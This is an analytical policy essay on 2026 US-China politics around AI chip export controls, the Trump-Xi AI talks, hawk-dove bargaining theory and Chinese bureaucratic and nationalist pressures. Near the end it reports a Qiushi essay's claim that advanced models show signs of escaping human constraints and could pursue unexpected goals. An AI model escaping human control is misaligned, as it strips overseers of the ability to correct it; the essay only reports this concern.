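Republican hawks had a good opportunity to attack Trump in 2025, but most did not. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* found that they kept raising concerns about Chinese technology but rarely challenged his deals. Democrats wanted to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the H20 sales, but no Republican would support a hearing. Banks opposed selling AI chips to China, yet his spokesperson said that he "trusts the president's judgment" and called Trump the strongest president ever on China. This resembles the hawk's advantage, since a Democrat who made the same deal could not have expected such trust.

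The GAIN AI Act suited this position because it gave Congress some control over exports without directly opposing Trump's decision on the H20. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks was still presenting a restrictive bill as loyal to Trump. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the bill "codifies President Trump's restrictions", although the committee version would have cancelled licences that Trump's administration had issued.

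Some hawks were less careful. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, openly opposed the H20 sales. *The Big Picture*, a review of China policy in Congress by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes Cotton and two other Republican senators as highly critical of the H200 decision. All three senators faced re-election in 2026, but in fairly safe seats. The review finds that members of both parties saw electoral benefits in hawkish proposals on China, and that Trump's voters favoured a tougher policy. It also forecast that China would be only a minor issue in the midterm elections. A Republican who attacked Trump over chips would therefore have risked a great deal for little reward, while a Democrat could do so freely.

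That restraint had weakened by December 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Huang told the Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smuggling was taking place, but that Nvidia had complied with the rules. Scott said that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Another Republican on the committee, John Kennedy, was ready to subpoena Trump's commerce secretary. He said there was "an appearance" that the department was not enforcing the controls (Hanson, 2026, *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*), but he gave no specific evidence that officials had knowingly let chips through.

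The harshest Republican criticism came a month after the election, when there were no immediate votes to win, so the scandal explains the timing better than electoral competition does. But the scandal cannot explain the bills, because senators had agreed in July to add them to the defence bill.

### Lobbying for sales

In the chip dispute, unlike in the missile gap, the largest commercial interest has favored trade. Bauerle Danzman reports that Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. At the December hearing, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat the GAIN AI Act.

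Opponents of the bills have also used the hawks' language, attacking a bill to restrict chip sales as soft on China. A few days before the January committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers criticised AI OVERWATCH online within two days, in strikingly similar words. Two of the posts contained the same typing error. Several described the Republican bill as a Democratic scheme to let the party's House leader approve chip sales to China. Some of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm with a history of undisclosed political campaigns, but nobody has established who paid for this one.

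In September an industry group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google urged Congress to leave the tracking bill out of the defence bill. Anthropic did not join the lobbying against the chip bills. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Both positions are consistent with commercial interest, because chipmakers profit from selling to Chinese customers that AI developers compete with.

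### The security case for controls

A politician can support export controls for reasons unrelated to elections. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the shortage of advanced chips the main thing preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI. Alibaba's leading AI scientist, who had no reason to impress American voters, gave a similar assessment in January 2026. He put the chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20 per cent at most, mainly because of the shortage.

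David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made the opposite case. He argued that the United States keeps some influence over Chinese developers if they rely on American chips, whereas a ban gives Huawei more customers. This is a serious argument, but China has weakened it by protecting its chipmakers whether or not Washington allowed sales. Beijing told its companies not to buy the H20, and it reportedly made some of them buy Chinese chips alongside the H200.

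Some of the hawks' claims go further than their evidence. Mast said in June 2026 that when American chips go to Chinese companies, "I jump to the conclusion" that the military gets them too, according to *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. That assumption is sensible when deciding whether to risk a sale, but it has not been established for every buyer.

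### What the dispute could do to safety talks

Chips are among the few things that China wants and the United States can supply. A president might offer them in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, for example. The Blackwell ban would rule out the most attractive offer for at least 18 months. It could also help an American negotiator, who could truthfully say that Congress would not allow more. Beijing's slow response to the H200 makes the value of such an offer uncertain. Some analysts think China was holding out for better chips, which Congress is about to withhold.

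Trading chips for safety would give China more computing power, which would make a secret project there easier. Even a president who thought the trade worthwhile would now face the charge Schumer made in September, of having "negotiated away" national security. Warren wants Congress to set chip policy by law so that talks with China cannot change it.

The bills have also angered Beijing. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the decision to add them to the defence bill as a new escalation. Xi still came to Washington two months later, so the proposals alone did not stop the two governments from talking, but passing them could have a stronger effect. The MATCH Act also risks a quarrel with the Netherlands. A limit on AI development would need Dutch help because the most important maker of chipmaking machines is based there.

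A politician can oppose chip sales to China and still support limits on AI. At the December hearing, Warren attacked the sales and, in the same statement, promised to fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. Democrats also wrote letters in 2026 calling for an AI pact with China.

The Chip Security Act could even make an agreement easier to verify. Under one method it allows, a chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. The signal and the reply each take about one millisecond to cover 200 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom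 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November Nvidia began requiring some foreign cloud companies to install its tracking software. The analyst Nick Patience says this software already tracks more than 100,000 chips.

The Chip Security Act provides less than an arms inspector would want. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the House text makes inspections optional and calls them "periodic", although surprise visits are much harder to evade. The government would have up to a year to impose the requirements. Tracking would cover only exported American chips, and would show their location but not what they were being used for. Limits on AI development would also have to cover Huawei's chips and those in American data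 centres.

China would also have to trust the tracking method. It cited security concerns when it told companies to avoid the H20, and it may regard a tracking device that Congress ordered as a spying tool. Negotiators might do better to use what engineers learn from the American system to build one that both governments can examine.

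## The Trump-Xi talks on AI in 2026

While Congress was trying to restrict chip sales to China, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they put no limit on what either country may build. Although Democrats often accused Trump of giving too much away to China, dozens of them asked him to seek more from the AI talks than he did.

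### Beijing in May

AI does not appear in the White House's detailed fact sheet on the Beijing visit. The fact sheet lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of American farm products, and the reopening of the Chinese market to American beef.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that he ranked the planned AI talks among the three most important achievements of the visit and thought they could start within four to eight weeks. Beijing confirmed less. In a statement published on gov.cn, a foreign ministry spokesperson said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed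 to hold a government dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda or date.

Even a dialogue was a change, because the last official talks on AI had taken place in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. But Bessent's timetable slipped, and on 3 September Xiao (2026) was still complaining in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks.

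### Washington in September

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the aims each side signaled before Xi's state visit. American officials wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, and floated the idea that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. The two governments would have to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington would have to show that any rules would also bind American companies.

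The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the United States had already mostly met the second condition. The Trump administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks and had got OpenAI to limit a release, but had exempted Chinese open-weight models from its unpublished licensing system. The United States therefore controlled American developers more tightly than Chinese ones.

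After the summit, both governments published the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes one item on AI, which establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures and added that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses the term "AI" throughout.

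Neither text defines what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments".

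The two armed forces also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, which is not about AI but could help if an autonomous weapon caused an accident. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that this emphasis on officials and procedures was an attempt to make the improved relationship last (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

### Shenzhen in November

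The leaders met again on 19 November. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump named "super intelligence", agriculture and energy as areas for more cooperation. The account does not mention the AI dialogue due that month or the incident channel. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

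Bessent described the most specific commitment in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no agreement on military AI, only Xi's general remark about human control.

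Bessent also described the understanding in two different ways. He first spoke of a human role in "any" military decision, which would cover a drone choosing a target. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would allow that drone to fire by itself once a general had approved the operation. Governments would find the second, narrower promise much easier to keep, since few leaders want a machine to start a war. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

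| Commitment | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI (May) | Bessent's remarks | Foreign ministry statement |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors (May) | Bessent's remarks | Not in the ministry's statement |
| An AI dialogue, with a meeting due in November (September) | White House fact sheet | Published list of results |
| A channel for AI incidents (September) | White House fact sheet | Published list of results |
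| Calling AI "super intelligence" (September) | White House fact sheet | Not in the list |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview | Not in the published account |

Only the September dialogue and the incident channel appear in documents from both governments. They are political commitments that a later president could drop, and they give hawks little to attack.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

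Trump's administration rejected a slowdown before the September summit began. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The following weekend Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow down to avoid a catastrophe. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic said it wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together.

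Trump answered on 14 September with three social media posts, described in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026). He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, that "Whoever wins AI — wins!" and that the United States was leading "by a lot".

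Bessent's claim was about what China intends to do. Neither man claimed that China was ahead, so the episode differs from the missile gap. Bessent's claim is a good objection to a unilateral American pause, but it does not settle whether China would accept a mutual one. The published accounts of the three summits record no proposal for a pause from either government. Xi has often called for human control of AI, but that is much less than an offer to slow down. The Center for American Progress observes that Bessent's remark could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change his mind or that nothing would change it.

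Trump and Bessent also had different reasons for refusing, and the difference matters to a negotiator. Suppose that a mutual pause is worth 4 points to the United States, a race with no agreement is worth 2, and a pause during which China secretly continues is worth 0. Signing makes sense only if the chance that China will comply is above 50 per cent. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough to raise the worst outcome from 0 to 1, that threshold would fall to one in three. Better verification could therefore win over someone with Bessent's objection. But a president who is confident of winning might value the race at 5. No amount of trust or inspection would then make a pause worth signing, because even full Chinese compliance would be worth only 4.

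### Democratic attacks and Democratic letters

Democrats mostly opposed the Beijing summit. Responsible Statecraft's *Are Democrats falling into a hawkish trap on China?* quotes Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan as saying, "The guy is about to give away the farm." Senator Chris Coons warned Trump to remember who Xi was before signing anything. Republicans went along with the summit or at least avoided criticising it openly. Their party had taken the harder line on China in Trump's first term, so the two parties had partly switched roles.

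Slotkin had an electoral reason for her position. The car industry employs about a fifth of Michigan's workers, according to the article, and she had introduced a bill to ban sales of Chinese cars. Other Democrats objected on principle. Jim McGovern, a progressive congressman, complained that Trump praised a leader who jails dissidents. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, raised the concern that the party was trying to "out-hawk" Trump for its own sake. It also reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna were using the thaw to push for cooperation on AI.

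The attacks continued in September. Senator Ron Wyden, speaking about broken trade promises and rare minerals, said Trump was "giving away the store", while the Republican Steve Daines praised the visit for bringing stability, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). Reed (2026), in *Lawmakers raise concerns about China as Trump hosts Chinese President Xi*, found that members of both parties questioned what the visit had achieved.

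On 18 September, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to ask for more diplomacy with China on AI. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four aims: shared safety standards and "red lines", a permanent crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. A week later, the summit produced a promise of the crisis channel.

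Seventeen Democratic senators went further on 23 September, in a letter to Trump that Chris Van Hollen organised. They wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI, with technical means of checking compliance. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development and cited the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes them as saying that AI was "too powerful" for the two countries not to discuss.

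On the same day, Chuck Schumer held his press conference demanding tighter chip controls. Elizabeth Warren is the clearest example of a politician on both sides of this divide. She signed the senators' letter, but she also sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act and has criticized Trump's chip sales. McGovern, who had attacked Trump's warmth towards Xi in May, signed the House letter. So did Kristen McDonald Rivet and Hillary Scholten, who represent districts in Slotkin's state.

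These positions are compatible, and signing the two letters made it harder for the signers to later attack an AI agreement just because it was with China.

But the letters carried little political risk for the Democrats who signed them, because members of the opposition could ask for a pact without having to defend its terms, and could criticise Trump whether or not he tried to get one. No Republican signed either letter. The 17 senators who signed were also 50 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty if everyone voted. The letters are therefore evidence that supporting AI diplomacy was respectable among Democrats, but not that a treaty could pass.

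### AI and China in the midterm campaign

Fears about AI had become a major issue in the midterm elections by mid-September, according to Edelson. China had not become a major issue in the campaign. Erik Sperling, who runs the advocacy group Just Foreign Policy, told Responsible Statecraft in May that China was "still functioning as a niche issue", partly because it was hard to turn into a campaign message. Trump linked the two subjects by saying that restrictions on AI would help China. Democrats won both houses in November, but voters had many other reasons to choose them, so the result is poor evidence of support for an AI agreement.

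Pew Research found that 34 per cent of Democrats had a favourable view of China, 16 points more than in 2023, and another poll found that 83 per cent opposed higher tariffs on Chinese goods. Such surveys are only a rough guide here because neither finding is about AI.

Answers to a poll question about AI would depend heavily on its wording. Someone asked whether the United States should "pause AI development" may picture American companies stopping alone, which is what Bessent warned against. The same person might welcome a pause that also bound China, then change their mind on hearing that Chinese inspectors would visit American data centres. A poll would have to ask about each of these arrangements separately to show how much support an agreement could keep during a hostile campaign.

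### Why the talks produced so little

Outbidding does not seem to have held the talks back. If it had, we would expect critics to have attacked the AI measures and Trump to have retreated from them. Critics instead concentrated on trade, chips and human rights, while 46 Democrats in Congress asked for AI diplomacy and few Republicans wanted to confront Trump. Trump was also less vulnerable to outbidding because he could not run for president again and had some of the advantage that hawks have when they negotiate with rivals.

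Trump did concede to the hawks on chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting and in the middle of the Nvidia scandal, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. The summit still went ahead, and Bessent announced the military understanding on 20 November. He also stressed that American companies had to stay ahead. He may have feared looking soft, but this is a guess.

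Trump's own opinions are a better explanation for the lack of limits. He rejected restrictions before the Washington summit, said during it that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", and opposed global rules again in Shenzhen. He does accept some control over AI, since his administration decides which American models companies may release. He seems to dislike rules that would bind him or reduce the American lead, and a dialogue and a hotline would do neither.

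Commercial interests help explain how the leaders spent their time. To Vima reported that, for Trump, the Beijing visit was about opening China's market to American business. The trade commitments included specific amounts, even for coal, of which China agreed to import 10 million tonnes or more over 2027 and 2028. But an incident channel would not reduce sales for American farmers or Boeing. The AI industry was also divided. Amodei wanted a slowdown, while Trump was defending the industry as a "Golden Goose".

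Mistrust and poor preparation probably explain why even the modest commitments were so vague. CCTV's demand for a line between security threats and competition reflected Chinese suspicion that Washington uses safety as an excuse to hold China back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The two sides also lacked shared definitions. The researcher Zilan Qian, cited by the Center for American Progress, observed that the Chinese have many different meanings for "loss of control", the danger that a joint warning system would most need to describe.

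Specialists could have worked on these problems, but the governments had not held official AI talks for over two years, and critics say Trump has sidelined the China experts in his national security staff. A hotline needs little trust, but officials must agree on who answers it and what counts as an emergency. That work could continue under a president who opposes limits. A verified pause would need both the technical work and a president who wanted one.

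Outbidding is the weakest of the four explanations for what happened in 2026, though it may have stopped some proposals before they became public. Trump never asked Congress to accept a limit on American AI, so it is unknown how Democrats or Republicans would have responded to one that year.

### Competing to look protective

Public fear of AI could also make politicians compete in the opposite direction, each promising more protection than the last. Two requests in September hinted at this. House Democrats asked for dialogue and red lines, citing warnings AI researchers had given the week before, and five days later the senators asked for a formal agreement and a possible pause. This was not necessarily outbidding, since the two groups sit in different chambers and were not running against each other, and the senators may just have been more worried.

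Trump answered by presenting himself as the guardrail instead of proposing a safety policy. He was relying on the image of strength that Friedman studied. An opponent would have to persuade voters that an agreement with inspections protects them better than a tough president does.

Competition of this kind would not always help an agreement. The easiest way for politicians to appear to protect the public from both AI and China is to support domestic safety rules and chip bans, neither of which requires Beijing's consent. The senators said that talks with China should not delay stronger safeguards at home. Politicians who had promised voters a complete halt might also reject a modest deal as too weak, as some liberal senators did with SALT II. A president could then lose votes from people who thought the agreement relied too much on trusting China, as well as from those who thought it restrained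 AI too little.

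## Whether similar pressure exists in China

Domestic politics in China could also threaten an AI agreement. Xi Jinping depends on officials, security services, the armed forces and large companies, and some of them could lose influence or money under an agreement. His government also pays attention to nationalist opinion. But Xi faces no competitive election or independent legislature, so no rival can run against him by promising to be tougher on America.

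### Leaders who do not answer to voters

Michael Goldfien, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that elections largely determine whether a hawk or a dove is better placed to make peace. A leader who wants better relations with a rival must be able to win support at home and willing to compromise abroad. Hawks are better at winning support because voters trust them, while doves are more willing to compromise.

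In a democracy the need for public support usually matters more, which gives hawks their advantage. In an autocracy the public can't vote the leader out, so a dove loses little by seeming too eager. A dovish autocrat can make bold offers and remove officials who object. A hawkish autocrat can also make peace but rarely wants to.

Foreign governments choose their partners with this in mind. Mao Zedong told Richard Nixon that he preferred right-wing leaders because they could do what the left only talked about. An American president would rather deal with an autocratic dove, who will probably return a concession and be able to keep a promise. A friendly foreign leader also makes an agreement easier to justify to American voters. Goldfien therefore expects the best results when a democratic hawk faces an autocratic dove.

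Many autocrats do answer to someone, such as a party leadership that can remove them. Goldfien replies that the hawk's advantage depends on leaders knowing more than the people they must persuade. Senior party figures tend to be experienced in foreign affairs, and the leader often relies on them for information, so they don't need a hawk's word that a deal is safe. This explains why a hawk would have no special advantage with them, but they could still block a deal they dislike.

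### Gorbachev and Sadat

Goldfien tests the theory on two cases. Ronald Reagan had made his name as an opponent of détente, so few Americans could suspect him of being soft on the Soviet Union. In July 1986 Nixon met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and advised him to negotiate with Reagan rather than wait for a more dovish president. Gorbachev was already inclined to negotiate and had replaced his long-serving foreign minister with someone more open to cooperation. Goldfien finds little sign that he worried about how the Soviet public would react. In late 1987 Gorbachev signed the treaty on medium-range missiles in Washington, which Trump later abandoned. By the time of the signing, 60 per cent of Americans thought Gorbachev was different from earlier Soviet leaders.

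The other case is the peace between Egypt and Israel. Menachem Begin, whom *Time* called a "superhawk", became Israel's prime minister in 1977. That September Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, sent an aide to meet the Israeli foreign minister in secret, and in November he flew to Jerusalem to address Israel's parliament. Egyptian security men broke up student protests against the trip. Several of Sadat's senior officials resigned during the peace process, but he continued it. Begin agreed to give back the Sinai Peninsula, and 75 per cent of Israelis supported the deal just before their parliament voted on it. The two countries have not fought a war since they made peace.

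Goldfien chose cases that differ in most other ways. Egypt and Israel had a shared border and a territorial dispute, while the superpowers had neither. Soviet power was declining, whereas Egypt had recently done better than expected in a war. Gorbachev answered to a party elite, while Sadat ruled personally. These differences make it less likely that one of these other factors explains both outcomes.

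But both cases paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove and ended in peace, so they can't show that other pairings do worse. Goldfien accepts this and suggests counting how often each kind of leader succeeds across all rivalries. The one contrast he mentions is that Israel made peace with the dovish King Hussein of Jordan but not with the hawkish Hafez al-Assad of Syria.

The two doves were not safe from domestic opponents either. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, and Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev ten years later, though for reasons that went well beyond arms control. An autocrat who makes peace may be less vulnerable to the public than a president is, but more vulnerable to assassination or a coup.

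Trump partly fits the role of democratic hawk. Goldfien does not classify Xi, but he ends by saying that the emergence of dovish leaders in Beijing could matter as much as a hawk in the West. On his theory, the lack of elections in China helps an agreement only if China's leader wants one.

AI may also weaken Goldfien's point about well-informed elites. A general who knows a lot about missiles may know little about how an AI system could escape control. If briefings his colleagues had not seen convinced Xi of the danger, he would have to persuade them, and a reputation for toughness might help him do so even without elections.

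### Nationalist opinion

Chinese leaders could still fear looking weak to the public. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) used two survey experiments to study how Chinese citizens judge their government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes. One described a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Respondents were more critical of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out. Approval also rose when officials presented restraint now as a path to success later.

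In surveys of 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015, respondents likewise approved substantially less of the government when it failed to follow through on threats or commitments, mainly because they worried about China's international reputation. Respondents judged a leader's performance in an imaginary military crisis in the first two waves and considered a hypothetical United Nations peacekeeping operation in the third.

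These findings suggest that Beijing has more room to negotiate than its rhetoric implies. It could denounce American chip controls, sign an AI agreement the same month and tell the public that patience would pay off. It might even lose some support if it openly broke a heavily publicized promise. But American hawks would also hear the denunciations, and they would take a Chinese official's talk of future success as a plan to use the agreement to catch up.

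The experiments dealt with military matters and territory, and citizens may care much less about a limit on AI training. They also measured approval, which can fall a long way without threatening a leader who controls the police and the press.

### The officials who would carry out a deal

In China, rivalry among officials is the closest substitute for party competition. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes Chinese AI policy as fragmented by design, with agencies pursuing overlapping agendas and checking one another's authority. Xi has divided AI policy among several senior leaders. For example, Cai Qi, his chief of staff, has influence over the security apparatus and the internet regulator, while Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology.

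The table lists the main bodies. The last column is an inference from their duties.

| Body | What it handles | What an agreement might need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | International talks on AI | Negotiators |
| Cyberspace Administration | Online content, algorithms and clearance of generative AI services | Control over which models companies release |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Shared testing methods |
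| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, data centres and chip supply | Limits on computing power |
| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence, cybercrime and network security | Incident reports and access for inspectors |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI | Promises about weapons |

China's foreign ministry would do much of the negotiating, but it cannot give orders to other agencies. Asia Society notes that no Chinese agency both specialises in testing the most advanced models and has authority over all the areas involved. The United States has a similar gap, because its testing centre cannot stop a company from releasing a model. An agreement could therefore fail in either country without hawks attacking it, because no one had both the knowledge and the power to carry it out.

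Some of these bodies have reasons to be wary of an agreement. Security services rarely welcome foreign inspectors. The armed forces have their own groups that watch for commercial breakthroughs and can pass assessments to the leadership. Like the US Air Force in the 1950s, the armed forces might gain from a high estimate of the rival's capabilities. Huawei sells more chips when hostility keeps Nvidia out of China. Companies have reportedly resisted early official efforts to list the data they hold, so they might also resist a rule requiring them to declare every large training run.

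None of this amounts to outbidding. Asia Society describes agencies with competing responsibilities, not officials who take harder lines on America to defeat one another. The competition could also work differently from an election, because an ambitious official has to please Xi, not voters. Officials might try to outdo each other in vigilance if Xi wanted confrontation, but if he wanted an agreement, they might compete to deliver one and hide their doubts from him.

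### A warning in the party's journal

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan. The essay says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

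The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. But *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage in a shorter article on 27 November, so the editors were evidently willing to draw more attention to it.

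Other parts of the essay would please a Chinese hawk. Qing Yuan argues that "certain countries" have damaged trust between the major powers through repeated export controls and exclusive clubs, making it difficult to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Politicians could defend cooperation on these even more easily than an incident hotline, but it would do nothing to stop an AI from escaping control.

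China's official proposals combine safety and ambition in much the same way. Xinhua reported that in July 2026 Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and a new World AI Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai. His 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative stresses fairness and respect for each country's path of development. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* adds that governance should not become a tool for containing a country's technology.

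The agencies in the table can support proposals such as training courses and human control of AI without giving up a data centre or admitting an inspector. The apparent consensus in Beijing is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a binding limit.

### How little outsiders can see

Chinese leaders settle their disputes in private, so when an official publication takes a hard line, outsiders can't easily tell whether it reflects Xi's opinion, a bargaining position or one agency's attempt to influence the rest. In Washington, researchers can compare a senator's speeches with recorded votes, and newspapers usually report quarrels between departments.

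Popular anger is just as hard to interpret. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* says that a wave of state-led nationalist outrage could show that the leadership is serious, but it could also be a bluff, a distraction from problems at home or a symptom of a struggle between factions. American hawks and doves can each choose the explanation that best supports their view, and the evidence may not prove either side wrong.

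### How hawks in each country could help the other

Suppose an American candidate claims in a speech that China is racing to build superintelligence when it is not. A Chinese official who wants a larger AI budget could quote the speech as proof that the United States will never accept limits. Beijing might then approve a project it would otherwise have postponed. A year after the speech, the inflated claim would have become accurate, and the candidate would point to the project as confirmation.

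Parts of this sequence are visible. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. Thorbecke attributes the fear to Washington's use of "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. The introduction to an August interview in Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) describes American alarm about Chinese models as close to panic and as part of nearly a decade of growing pressure. Thorbecke also quotes Sheehan, who expects each government to "assume the worst" about the other unless it can see what the other is doing about safety.

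Even attempts at cooperation can add to the suspicion. Chinese researchers say they need access to AI systems to assess their safety, but Asia Society thinks Washington can easily take this as an attempt to obtain American technology. When American companies let the US government test their models, Beijing sees further proof that the companies work for the national security state.

No source here documents the whole sequence in AI. The Chinese complaints are mostly about export controls, which are government actions, not campaign claims. They do not show that an official in Beijing won an argument by quoting an American politician, or that the leadership changed a decision as a result. China also had its own economic and military reasons to develop AI quickly, and it published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, before most of the American speeches. The feedback between hawks is therefore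 a plausible but unconfirmed inference. Confirming it would probably take internal Chinese records, like the Soviet ones that historians read only after the Cold War.

Reassurance can also cross borders, as Gorbachev's popularity in America showed. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had attracted attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same dangers. Americans who want an agreement can now quote the *Qiushi* essay to show that people in Beijing share their fear. But quoting it would not rebut Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause", because Qing Yuan never proposes a pause.

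## Warning signs and how to read them

The historical cases suggest seven signs of outbidding to look for in Washington, where the government publishes some of the measurements that people can use to spot exaggerated claims. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, and a dispute over missiles in the 1990s shows how hard it can be to tell threat inflation from a reasonable warning.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

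In November 1995 American intelligence agencies predicted that over the next 15 years no new country would acquire a ballistic missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states. Many Republicans in Congress wanted a national missile defence, but the forecast gave no urgent reason to build one. Some accused the agencies of playing down the threat for political reasons.

Congress ordered an independent review under Robert Gates, a former CIA director. His panel's findings, in the CIA's *Missile Threats* (1996), cleared the analysts of political bias and judged their technical case even stronger than they had presented it. China, for example, had needed more than 20 years to develop one of its intercontinental missiles. But the panel called the estimate "politically naive" and thought it foolish to have paid so little attention to Alaska and Hawaii. In the GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats*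 (1996), Congress's auditors also criticized the agencies for stating their main conclusion with a certainty that their evidence did not support.

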